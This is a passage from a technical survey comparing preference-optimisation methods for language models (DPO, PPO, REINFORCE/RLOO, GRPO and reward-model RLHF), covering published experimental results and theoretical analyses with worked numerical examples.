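Offline DPO raised every OffSeeker score by 1.0 to 3.9 points, and the finished agent scored about the same as WebExplorer overall. This is good evidence that offline training can produce a competitive research agent, and Zhou and colleagues take it as evidence that a strong one doesn't need online reinforcement learning. But most of OffSeeker's ability was already present after SFT, and the two agents were trained on different data, so comparing their scores doesn't measure how much offline DPO or online reinforcement learning contributed.

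Comparisons within a single system are more informative, but their results are mixed. Online reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion-parameter agent WebSailor-V2 from 28.3% to 44.1% on BrowseComp-ZH, a much larger gain than OffSeeker got from offline DPO. The 9-billion-parameter DeepDive fell from 15.7% to 15.1% on the same test after online reinforcement learning. OffSeeker's preference pairs also came from its own SFT model, the kind of offline data that worked best for Tang and colleagues.

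The stronger argument for OffSeeker is its cost. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 steps of online training with GRPO and paid about $350 in search fees. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. They used this run to measure the expense and did not train a matched online model to compare with the DPO model, so we don't know how much accuracy OffSeeker gave up by training offline.

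## Different optimisers on freshly sampled answers

Tang and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed where the answers came from. The converse experiment is to sample every answer from the current policy and change the optimiser. If PPO works mainly because its answers are fresh, a simpler optimiser trained on fresh answers should do about as well.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested this by removing PPO's value model, its clipping and its separate treatment of each token. This leaves REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992.

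### REINFORCE and its leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE treats a whole answer as one action. Its update is proportional to

(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for that answer, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect. The average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers is zero, so subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged. A good baseline only makes the update less noisy.

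The simplest baseline is a running average of all rewards so far. It takes no account of the prompt, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can look good and an excellent answer to a hard one can look bad. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) corrects for this by sampling k answers to each prompt and comparing each one with the average of the others:

(1/k) · Σ_i [R_i − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j] · ∇ log π(y_i|x).

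Suppose the policy writes four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, leaving the KL penalty aside.

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |

The update makes answers 1 and 4 more likely and answers 2 and 3 less likely. Each answer's baseline leaves out that answer's own reward, so the baseline is independent of the answer. RLOO needs no value model, so it uses three models instead of PPO's four.

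### Why a pretrained model needs fewer safeguards

Researchers developed PPO for agents that usually start from random behaviour. These agents' updates are very noisy, and one bad update can ruin the policy. After pretraining and SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each point in an answer. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this makes large, destructive updates much less likely.

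The value model reduces noise by replacing part of the actual outcome with a prediction, which introduces bias when the prediction is wrong. A PPO setting called λ controls this trade-off. At λ = 1 the advantage uses the answer's full reward, and at lower values it relies more on the value model's predictions. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama 7B on the Helpful and Harmless data with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward was highest at 1 and fell with each reduction, so bias was evidently a bigger problem than noise.

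Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch on average, and training went slightly better without it. Treating each token as a separate action also helped little, which is unsurprising when the reward model scores only finished answers.

These findings fit Xu and colleagues' dialogue results, where basic PPO already achieved most of the possible gain. They may not carry over to the programming problems, where basic PPO did worse than the SFT model. This may be because successes are rare, which makes the updates noisy even with a strong starting model.

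### RLOO against PPO, RAFT and DPO

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model for both datasets and Llama 7B for the dialogues only. For each dataset and starting model, all the online methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 judged the results against the human-written summaries or, for the dialogues, the dataset's preferred replies. RAFT, which imitates the best of several samples, is the only online method that doesn't use a policy gradient.

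| Method | Answers per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 1 | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient on each token | 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
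| DPO | Fixed pairs | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

With four answers per prompt, RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The largest gap is doubtful because PPO's replies in the Llama experiment averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, which suggests something went wrong with the PPO run. Xu and colleagues' tuned PPO beat DPO on the same dialogues. RLOO also learned from more answers per prompt than PPO did.

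REINFORCE with one answer per prompt is the closer comparison, and on summaries it beat PPO by only 3.1 points. This is better evidence that PPO's extra parts are unnecessary for such tasks than that they do harm. Spangher and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sweep, where simple policy-gradient methods were among the best and PPO was not.

The comparison with DPO changes both the optimiser and whether the answers are fixed or fresh. Comparing RLOO with RAFT is a cleaner test of the optimiser, because both learned from fresh answers scored by the same reward model. Averaged over the three experiments, RLOO led RAFT by about 5 points with two answers per prompt and about 2 with four. RLOO with two answers even averaged slightly higher than RAFT with four, at 61.3% against 59.5%.

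The likely reason is that RAFT discards every answer except the best, while RLOO learns from the worse ones too. RAFT also depends heavily on identifying the best answer correctly. Adding large random errors to the rewards lowered RAFT's reward much more than RLOO's. RLOO's advantage may therefore come less from policy gradients as such than from learning from bad answers, which DPO also does.

The study used no human raters, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not examine over-optimisation. A method that raises the proxy reward more efficiently could also over-optimise sooner.

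### DPO and GRPO at different sampling intervals

DPO can also train on fresh answers, so comparing it with a policy-gradient method tests more directly whether a policy gradient is necessary. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO, starting both from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its work on DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, and later used it to train the reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates

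A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, they would be ±0.5, which is RLOO's ±2/3 multiplied by a constant. Lanchantin and colleagues left out this division. They also updated the policy only once on each batch, so they needed no clipping. Their version of GRPO was therefore very close to RLOO, apart from where the KL penalty enters the calculation.

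For DPO, they varied the synchronisation interval s, the number of training updates before the model that generates the answers receives a copy of the latest policy. Online DPO has s = 1. In offline DPO, s is infinite, so all the answers come from the starting model. Settings in between, such as s = 10, are called semi-online.

The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, and a program checked each final answer against the known one. DPO used one correct and one incorrect answer, chosen at random from those the model had generated. For instruction following, the team used 1,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the answers, and DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request. GRPO used all the answers and their scores.

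The results below are accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two automatic tests of instruction following, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. GPT-4 judged the answers for AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged those for Arena-Hard.

| Method | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
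| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on each test. The same checker or reward model labelled the answers in both cases, so a better judge cannot explain the difference, although it might in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

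The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less. Their mathematics scores differed by less than one percentage point, which is within or close to the measurement error. On instruction following, online DPO led by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and GRPO led by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. Online DPO took the lead on Arena-Hard when GPT-4 replaced GPT-4o as the judge, and it led on AlpacaEval 2 with either judge.

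GRPO learned from every answer in a group, while DPO learned from only two, so the researchers also tried a version of DPO that pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. On mathematics, neither this change nor adding the GRPO loss to the new version made a substantial difference.

Changing what the reward measured affected the results far more than changing the optimiser. Online DPO on the WildChat requests alone reduced MATH500 accuracy to 35.0%, well below the starting model's. Training on both kinds of task restored it to 57.3% and raised the Arena-Hard score from 50.4 to 57.1.

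### Changes in length and variety

Online DPO training often diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues made this less common by changing a setting in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. The setting prevents Adam from making large updates when the gradient is close to zero.

When the researchers kept DPO's reference model fixed instead of updating it along with the generator, answers to mathematics problems sometimes became drastically shorter, and the reward on held-out problems fell as the answers shortened. They suspect that the starting model's mixture of very short and very long answers contributed. On instruction following, answers grew longer because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher, so the researchers divided rewards by length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

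The policies also became less varied. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply in mathematics training under both GRPO and online or semi-online DPO. Offline DPO showed no similar fall, but the researchers measured its entropy on answers from the unchanged starting model, so the result doesn't show whether training reduced variety. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably prevent the fall. Entropy fell less on instruction following, where rewards were graded instead of simply right or wrong. The loss of variety probably comes more from repeated training against a checkable reward than from the policy gradient, since it occurred under both GRPO and DPO on the same task.

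In mathematics training with fresh answers, the probability of the preferred answers did not fall substantially, and adding an imitation term to keep it from falling brought no benefit. This supports the idea that sampling new answers during training can limit likelihood displacement, the drop in preferred answers' probability that Razin and colleagues found with fixed pairs.

### GRPO as a comparison between good and bad answers

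The similar results have a mathematical explanation, at least when rewards are either 1 or 0. Let p be the share of correct answers in a group. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one −√(p/(1 − p)). Averaging over the group gives an update proportional to

√(p(1 − p)) · [average of ∇ log π over correct answers − average of ∇ log π over incorrect answers].

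The bracket has the same form as the one in DPO's gradient, but with averages in place of one preferred and one rejected answer. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a sum over every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer.

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) concludes that GRPO is in effect an online form of DPO. It also argues that groups help because they contrast correct and incorrect answers, whereas the usual explanation is that more answers give a better estimate of the expected reward. The same model writes both kinds of answer to the same prompt, so their gradients share much of their noise, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of it. If the correlation between the gradients is ρ, the best weighting reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) times its original value, or 36% when ρ is 0.8. The benefit could disappear in a model trained from scratch,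 whose answers might have little in common, so this argument also depends on a pretrained starting point.

If contrast is what matters, two answers per prompt should be enough. With two, GRPO assigns +1 to the better answer and −1 to the worse, or zero to both if their rewards are equal. Wu and colleagues report that this version kept 98.1% of 16-answer GRPO's performance on reasoning tasks, using 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time.

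With two answers per prompt, the advantages still reflect the prompt's difficulty when averaged over many updates. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer gets +1 when the other answer is wrong and 0 when both are right. Its average advantage is therefore 1 − p, which is the reward minus the expected reward, as a baseline is meant to give. In a large group, this difference is also divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At p = 0.1, a correct answer then has an advantage of 3, compared with an average of 0.9 with two answers, so larger groups put more weight on rare successes.

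Larger groups have other advantages. At p = 0.1, a group of two contains both a correct and an incorrect answer only 18% of the time, compared with about 81% for a group of 16. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training fluctuated more with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on models with 7 billion parameters. The models learned most from a given number of different problems with groups of 32, but small groups worked better when computing power was limited. Groups of two may therefore save computation without giving the best results.

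### Where GRPO and DPO differ

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that the GRPO and DPO objectives are not identical in general. In its example, answers a, b, c and d have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only a and b, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. With all four in the group, b is above average, so its advantage becomes about +0.4 and a's about +1.3. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.9, and training now makes b more likely instead of less. The DPO loss for the pair of a and b does not depend on c and d.

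This doesn't contradict the result with two answers per prompt, since in that case there are no other answers to change the comparison. Gaikwad classifies RLOO with GRPO, but the difference is smaller for RLOO because the gap between two answers' advantages depends only on their own rewards and the group size.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) objects more broadly to treating DPO as a kind of policy gradient. It argues that DPO replaces the problem of maximising reward with a classification problem, and that benchmark comparisons which overlook this can mislead. That is a fair description of DPO on fixed pairs. It applies less well to online DPO, as one special case demonstrates. If developers refresh the reference model at every update, the policy and the reference model are identical when each gradient is computed. All implicit rewards are then zero, the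 weight in DPO's gradient is one half, and the update for a pair is

(β/2) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

If we ignore the KL penalty and any adjustment for length, GRPO with two answers makes the same update as online DPO in this case, except for the factor β, which acts like a change in the learning rate. Online DPO is therefore equivalent to a policy-gradient method here, though it usually isn't one. Refreshing the reference model also prevented the collapse in length on mathematics, so it is unsurprising that the two methods scored so similarly there.

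The losses separate when the policy moves away from the answers it is learning from. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, describe this by giving each answer in a group a share that reflects how much its probability has grown since sampling. All K answers begin with a share of 1/K. The rewards define target shares,

w_i = e^(R_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(R_j/τ),

where τ is 1 for RLOO and the standard deviation of the rewards for GRPO. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the target under RLOO is about 37% for each correct answer and 13% for each incorrect one. GRPO's target is sharper, at about 44% and 6%.

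Qu and colleagues prove that, at the moment of sampling, a policy-gradient step is exactly a step towards these targets, measured by a KL divergence. The match worsens as the policy changes, because the advantages stay fixed. In the example, the policy reaches RLOO's target once the correct answers have become about 2.7 times as likely relative to the incorrect ones. Without clipping or new samples, a policy gradient would keep raising that ratio. DPO's weight shrinks as the gap between its two answers grows, though it never reaches zero. The gradient of the listwise loss that Qu's team proposes is zero at the target and reverses beyond it.

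They report that this loss gave higher accuracy than policy gradients with the same targets, in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry. The developers ran these tests themselves, using only checkable rewards. Even so, the results suggest that a standard policy gradient is not always the best way to use a group of fresh answers.

An exact optimiser would remove some of these differences. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that online DPO and repeatedly fitting a reward model produce the same sequence of policies if both collect the same comparisons, can represent the same policies and solve every step exactly. Real training runs are far from exact, so step size, clipping and the age of the samples still matter.

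### How fresh the answers need to be

On mathematics, DPO could train for 100 updates on answers from the same version of the model without measurably worse results. On instruction following, training with the same interval was too unstable to use. An interval of 10 updates came close to online DPO on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, it was 7.4 points behind online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but less than two points behind with GPT-4.

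The number of updates probably matters less than how much the policy changes during them. The instruction data had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates covered all of them and 100 would have gone through them about three times. The mathematics data had more than 250,000 problems, so the model would have seen far fewer of them twice between refreshes. The settings for the two tasks also differed, so researchers have to find the safe interval by experiment. Within that interval, semi-online training can generate many answers in parallel while the policy is still learning from earlier ones.

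In these experiments, the policy gradient added little on ordinary single-turn tasks once the answers were fresh enough. REINFORCE worked without most of PPO's components, and online DPO did about as well as GRPO. RLOO's lead over RAFT suggests that learning from worse answers as well as better ones helps more than the particular formula. But the formula can still matter. Li found that one GRPO variant made a model much worse at mathematics.

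Neither Ahmadian and colleagues nor Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with a well-tuned PPO, so it is unclear why Xu and colleagues' repeated DPO matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful. More frequent sampling might have closed that gap, or PPO might have had a real advantage on that data. It is also unclear how the methods compare on tasks with many steps. An agent that searches the web receives new information after each action, so crediting individual steps could be more useful there than in a single reply.

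## What theory says about when RLHF and DPO differ

Experiments have not settled whether well-tuned PPO has a real advantage over DPO on preference data, or what would cause it. Theory can isolate possible causes by changing one condition at a time. In the theoretical papers, "RLHF" means fitting a reward model to preference pairs and then finding the policy with the highest KL-penalised reward. Most of the theorems assume that training finds this policy exactly, which makes PPO and REINFORCE equivalent. If RLHF beats DPO under that assumption, the cause must be the separate reward model or the use of the policy's own samples, not the policy gradient.

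*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions under which both methods reach the optimal policy. They include Bradley–Terry preferences and exact training, which DPO's derivation also assumes, as well as unlimited comparisons that cover all possible answers, a reward model that can represent the true reward, and a policy that can represent the optimal policy. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, and RLHF and DPO behave differently when a condition fails.

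### Answers missing from the preference data

*The Importance of Online Data* compares how much coverage RLHF and DPO need. Coverage is how well the answers in the data represent those a policy might write. The paper assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the data. Global coverage holds if there is a number C such that no possible policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference model does. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

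By the first theorem, a policy without global coverage can fit the true reward almost perfectly on the reference model's answers and still score infinitely badly on the KL-penalised objective. In Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, the reference model writes y₁ and y₂ equally often and never writes y₃. Suppose that labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ only 60% of the time, instead of always as in the original, and that β is 1. The optimal policy then gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A policy with probabilities of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10 has the same DPO loss, because the ratio between y₁ and y₂ is the same. But its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because it writes y₃ 10% of the time and the reference model never does.

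RLHF avoids the problem if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. By the second theorem, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is then at most 2R/β. The reference model has no KL penalty, and no policy can beat its average score by more than 2R. A policy with a penalty above 2R would therefore do worse than the reference model, so RLHF would not produce it.

Two further theorems bound how far each method can fall short of the optimum. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers, DPO's shortfall is at most a multiple of C√ε. RLHF has the same bound with C replaced by the local coverage constant, which is never larger than C and can be much smaller.

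The comparison assumes that the reward model's scores are limited but DPO's implicit rewards are not. The researchers accept that RLHF could fail too if the reward model gave y₃ an unlimited score. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while nothing similar limits a policy's implicit reward. The limit on KL divergence can also be very loose. With scores between −2 and 2 and β at 0.1, it is 40 nats, about twice the divergence that Stiennon and colleagues' least constrained PPO policy reached.

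A language model gives every answer some probability, so global coverage holds, but its constant C can be enormous. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 10%, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference model. C must then be at least 10¹⁰⁰, which makes DPO's guarantee useless. That doesn't prove DPO will fail, since the theorem describes the worst case.

The researchers tested their explanation with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is measured on new answers from the current policy, which need no labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised DPO's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO.

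So on-policy samples can help even if nobody judges them. HyPO still had a lower win rate on the summaries than published PPO results, and the researchers suggest this may be because a separate reward model generalises better. Xu and colleagues' dialogue results without a KL penalty also suggest a cause other than controlling KL divergence.

A model can generalise from the comparisons in its data to replies that nobody judged. Suppose the panicking user could get a practical reply, a mixed reply or a mainly empathetic one, and the model's scores for the three must be evenly spaced. Labellers compare only the first two and prefer the mixed reply 73% of the time. With β at 1 and a reference model that writes all three equally often, the model trained with DPO writes them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, respectively. Both replies in the data become less likely, while the empathetic reply, which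 nobody judged, doubles in probability. This is an improvement if people prefer more empathy, and a mistake if they would find the empathetic reply unhelpful.

*The Importance of Online Data* reports a simulation of the favourable case, with 100 answers described by 16 shared features and comparisons among only 50 of them. Both online reinforcement learning and DPO made the best answer more likely, although it was missing from the data, while the preferred answers in the data became less likely. In a second simulation, the answers had no shared features, and DPO made unseen answers more likely on average, although the data contained no information about their quality. When preferred answers become less likely, as Razin and colleagues studied, it can therefore be a sign of either useful generalisation or error.

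### Policies that cannot fit every preference

Full coverage is not enough if the policy is too limited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that labellers compared more often. These weights matter only when the policy can't represent the true reward exactly. DPO then has to sacrifice accuracy on some pairs, and which ones depends on how often labellers compared each pair.

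In their example, three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives them equal probability. Training can adjust only one number, θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of y₁ relative to y₃ therefore lowers the probability of y₂, the best answer. With β at 1, the results are as follows.

| Training | y₁ (reward 2) | y₂ (reward 3) | y₃ (reward 1) | Average reward |
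|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between y₁ and y₃ | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between y₁ and y₂ | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

The labellers have the same preferences in both DPO rows, but comparing the wrong pair of responses too often makes the DPO policy worse than the reference model, even with unlimited data. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward below the reference model's, because it can always keep the reference model, which has no KL penalty.

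The example also shows that global coverage alone isn't enough for DPO's guarantee. The reference model writes each answer a third of the time, so C is only 3. But the guarantee also requires a small error ε, which this policy cannot achieve.

Shi and colleagues prove that if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimal policy, RLHF still finds the best policy available, while DPO may not. In their example, y₁ and y₂ each have a reward of 12 and y₃ has a reward of 0. The policy must keep y₃'s log probability halfway between those of the other two. Labellers split evenly between y₁ and y₂ and nearly always prefer either to y₃. Making y₁ more likely than y₃ also makes y₃ more likely than y₂, which improves the fit on one pair but worsens it on another, so DPO fits the preferences best by making all three equally likely. RLHF can instead make one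 good answer unlikely to reduce the probability of y₃. With β at 1 and a limit on how far the policy can move, the RLHF policy produces y₃ only 12% of the time.

Fresh samples do not solve this problem. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can reach the same poor solution, even with a sampling method designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's. This may be one reason Xu and colleagues' repeated DPO became as safe as PPO but stayed much less helpful, though they did not test this explanation.

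Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the data an adjustable offset. The offsets can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty discourages offsets that would change which policy is best. After training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, they measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. Accuracy was 39.3% with AuxDPO, 27.1% with DPO and 25.4% for the starting model.

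This suggests that some of DPO's weakness can be fixed without reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because the extra adjustable numbers could help for other reasons and the experiment did not include PPO. The theory behind AuxDPO also assumes that β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, but developers often use values of 0.1 or less.

### Reward models that are too simple

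DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is restricted but the policy is not. Shi and colleagues show this by changing their earlier example so that the reward model must score y₃ halfway between y₁ and y₂. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and returns the reference model. DPO finds the optimal policy because it never fits that reward model. Shi and colleagues predict the following for unlimited data and exact training:

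| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimal policy** | Both methods find it | DPO finds it, RLHF may not |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

In the bottom right case, RLHF and offline DPO give the same result if the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards that the policy can. Online DPO can then beat both. Shi and colleagues give an example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the same restriction on the policy as before. Policies trained with offline DPO or RLHF write the best answer about 59% of the time, compared with 87% for online DPO. As the policy changes, more of the new pairs contain the best answer, so training uses more of the policy's limited flexibility on that answer.

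Which case describes a language model is uncertain. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task because it must choose each token before the answer is finished. Define q as the value of choosing a token. For the last token, q is the reward of the finished answer. For an earlier token,

q(token) = β · log E[e^(q(next token)/β)],

where E is the average over next tokens from the reference model.

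In a simple example with four possible answers, two begin with A and have rewards of 2 and 0, and two begin with B and each have a reward of 1. With β at 1, B's value is 1. If the reference model, having started with A, reaches the answer with a reward of 2 half the time, A's value is 1.43, and the optimal policy should make A more common. If it reaches that answer only 10% of the time, A's value is 0.49, and the policy should make A less common. The finished answers have the same rewards in both cases, so a reward model would have nothing new to learn.

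This shows that the policy must learn a more complicated function, but not that a large network will fail to learn it. Developers also sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did, which makes the reward model more likely to be limited.

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the limited policy and an exact reward, while online DPO did better with the limited reward model and a fully trained policy. These results support the theory, but because the researchers imposed the limitations themselves, the results don't show how often such limitations matter in practice.

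The researchers also see earlier experiments as support. In Rafailov and colleagues' original study, DPO beat PPO on film reviews, which the researchers attribute to a weak reward model. But a weak reward model cannot explain why DPO also beat the version of PPO trained on the true scores.

### Errors from limited data

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that standard reinforcement learning methods can learn from preferences with little or no more difficulty than from true rewards, if a known formula, such as Bradley–Terry, links the two. RLHF and DPO may still need different numbers of preference comparisons.

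Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculate how far each method's average true reward falls below the best possible. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features and that the policy is log-linear, meaning its log probabilities are weighted sums of d_P known features, apart from a normalising term. With n comparisons and exact training, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are

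RLHF: β · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R/n)

DPO: β · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + d_P/(βn).

The first term is the same for both methods. It is the reward lost by staying near the reference model instead of using π_opt, the policy with the highest reward. The second is the error from limited data. Suppose both dimensions are 100 and β is 0.1. With 10,000 comparisons, the second term is 0.1 for both methods. With a million, it falls to 0.01 for RLHF and 0.001 for DPO. But with 1,000 policy features and 10,000 comparisons, DPO's error is 1, as large as the whole range of rewards in this model. The theory therefore favours DPO when data is plentiful and the policy is not much more complex than the reward, and RLHF when the reward is much simpler than the policy.

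These formulas cannot predict the results of a real training run. If d_P were the number of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, the formulas would give DPO a huge error with the 60,908 pairs of UltraFeedback, yet DPO improved Ivison and colleagues' model with that data. Pretraining, small updates and short training probably restrict the policy far more than its parameter count suggests. The formulas also assume that the features are fixed in advance, while a real network learns them.

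Nika and colleagues identify another possible advantage for DPO. If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, RLHF has an error that more data cannot remove. DPO instead has an extra error term equal to β times a KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and the ideal one. Developers can reduce this term by lowering β as they collect more data. But lowering β does not always help. In Shi and colleagues' first example, the DPO-trained model gives all three answers equally often whatever the value of β, so it produces the bad answer a third of the time.

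RLHF can need fewer comparisons than DPO even if the reward model and policy have the same number of features. Shi and colleagues study two-token answers in which only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. A reward model can be learned from less data because so few features matter. In DPO, the policy's choice of first token has to reflect the value of the second, and that value can depend on all d features. The researchers prove that with n comparisons, the squared error on the training pairs can be as low as about (k·log d)/n for the reward model, but no better than about d/n for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's bound is about 14 times smaller than DPO's.

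The lower limit for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², which is a million comparisons in this example. The reward model's better rate also requires a search for the best small set of features, which is generally too slow for large problems. Shi and colleagues offer a faster method, but its guaranteed error is about √(k·log d/n). With a million comparisons, that is 0.008, worse than DPO's 0.001. The proof therefore establishes an advantage only for reward models trained with the slow search, and developers normally train reward models without any explicit search for sparse features.

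An experiment by Shi and colleagues supports this more directly. They trained GPT-2 Large as an ordinary reward model and with DPO on the same 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, labelled for the better answer in one test and the safer answer in another. When there were fewer comparisons, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. Neither model used a special method for sparse rewards, so the advantage must have come from some other difference in how the two models learn or generalise.

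## Why a reward model trained on the same data can still help

The reward model in Shi and colleagues' experiment learned from the same comparisons as the DPO model, so it had no extra information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a reward model first makes no difference under ideal conditions, but reports experiments in which it does. The paper's explanation is that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one.

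### The information argument

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to a set of comparisons, has the policy write 25 new replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation, and ranks them with the reward model. Nobody has read the 25 replies, so the ranking can reflect only the earlier comparisons and whatever the model learned in pretraining, both of which are also available to DPO.

Swamy and colleagues support this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Leaving pretraining aside, a reward model depends on people's preferences only through the recorded comparisons, so

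I(preferences; reward model) ≤ I(preferences; comparisons).

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Fitting a reward model can lose information, for instance by missing a pattern in the comparisons, but neither fitting the model nor using it to label new answers can add any. *RLHF without RL* makes the same point less formally.

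In principle, a developer could calculate the best policy for a reward model from the scores of all possible answers, without sampling, but there are far too many answers to do this in practice.

The inequality limits how much information the training data can contain, but not how easily a training run can use it. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Someone who has the product gains no information, in this technical sense, from being told the primes, but is spared that computation.

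### When RLHF and direct training give the same policy

The log probability of an answer can itself serve as a reward:

r_π(x, y) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t) = log π(y|x).

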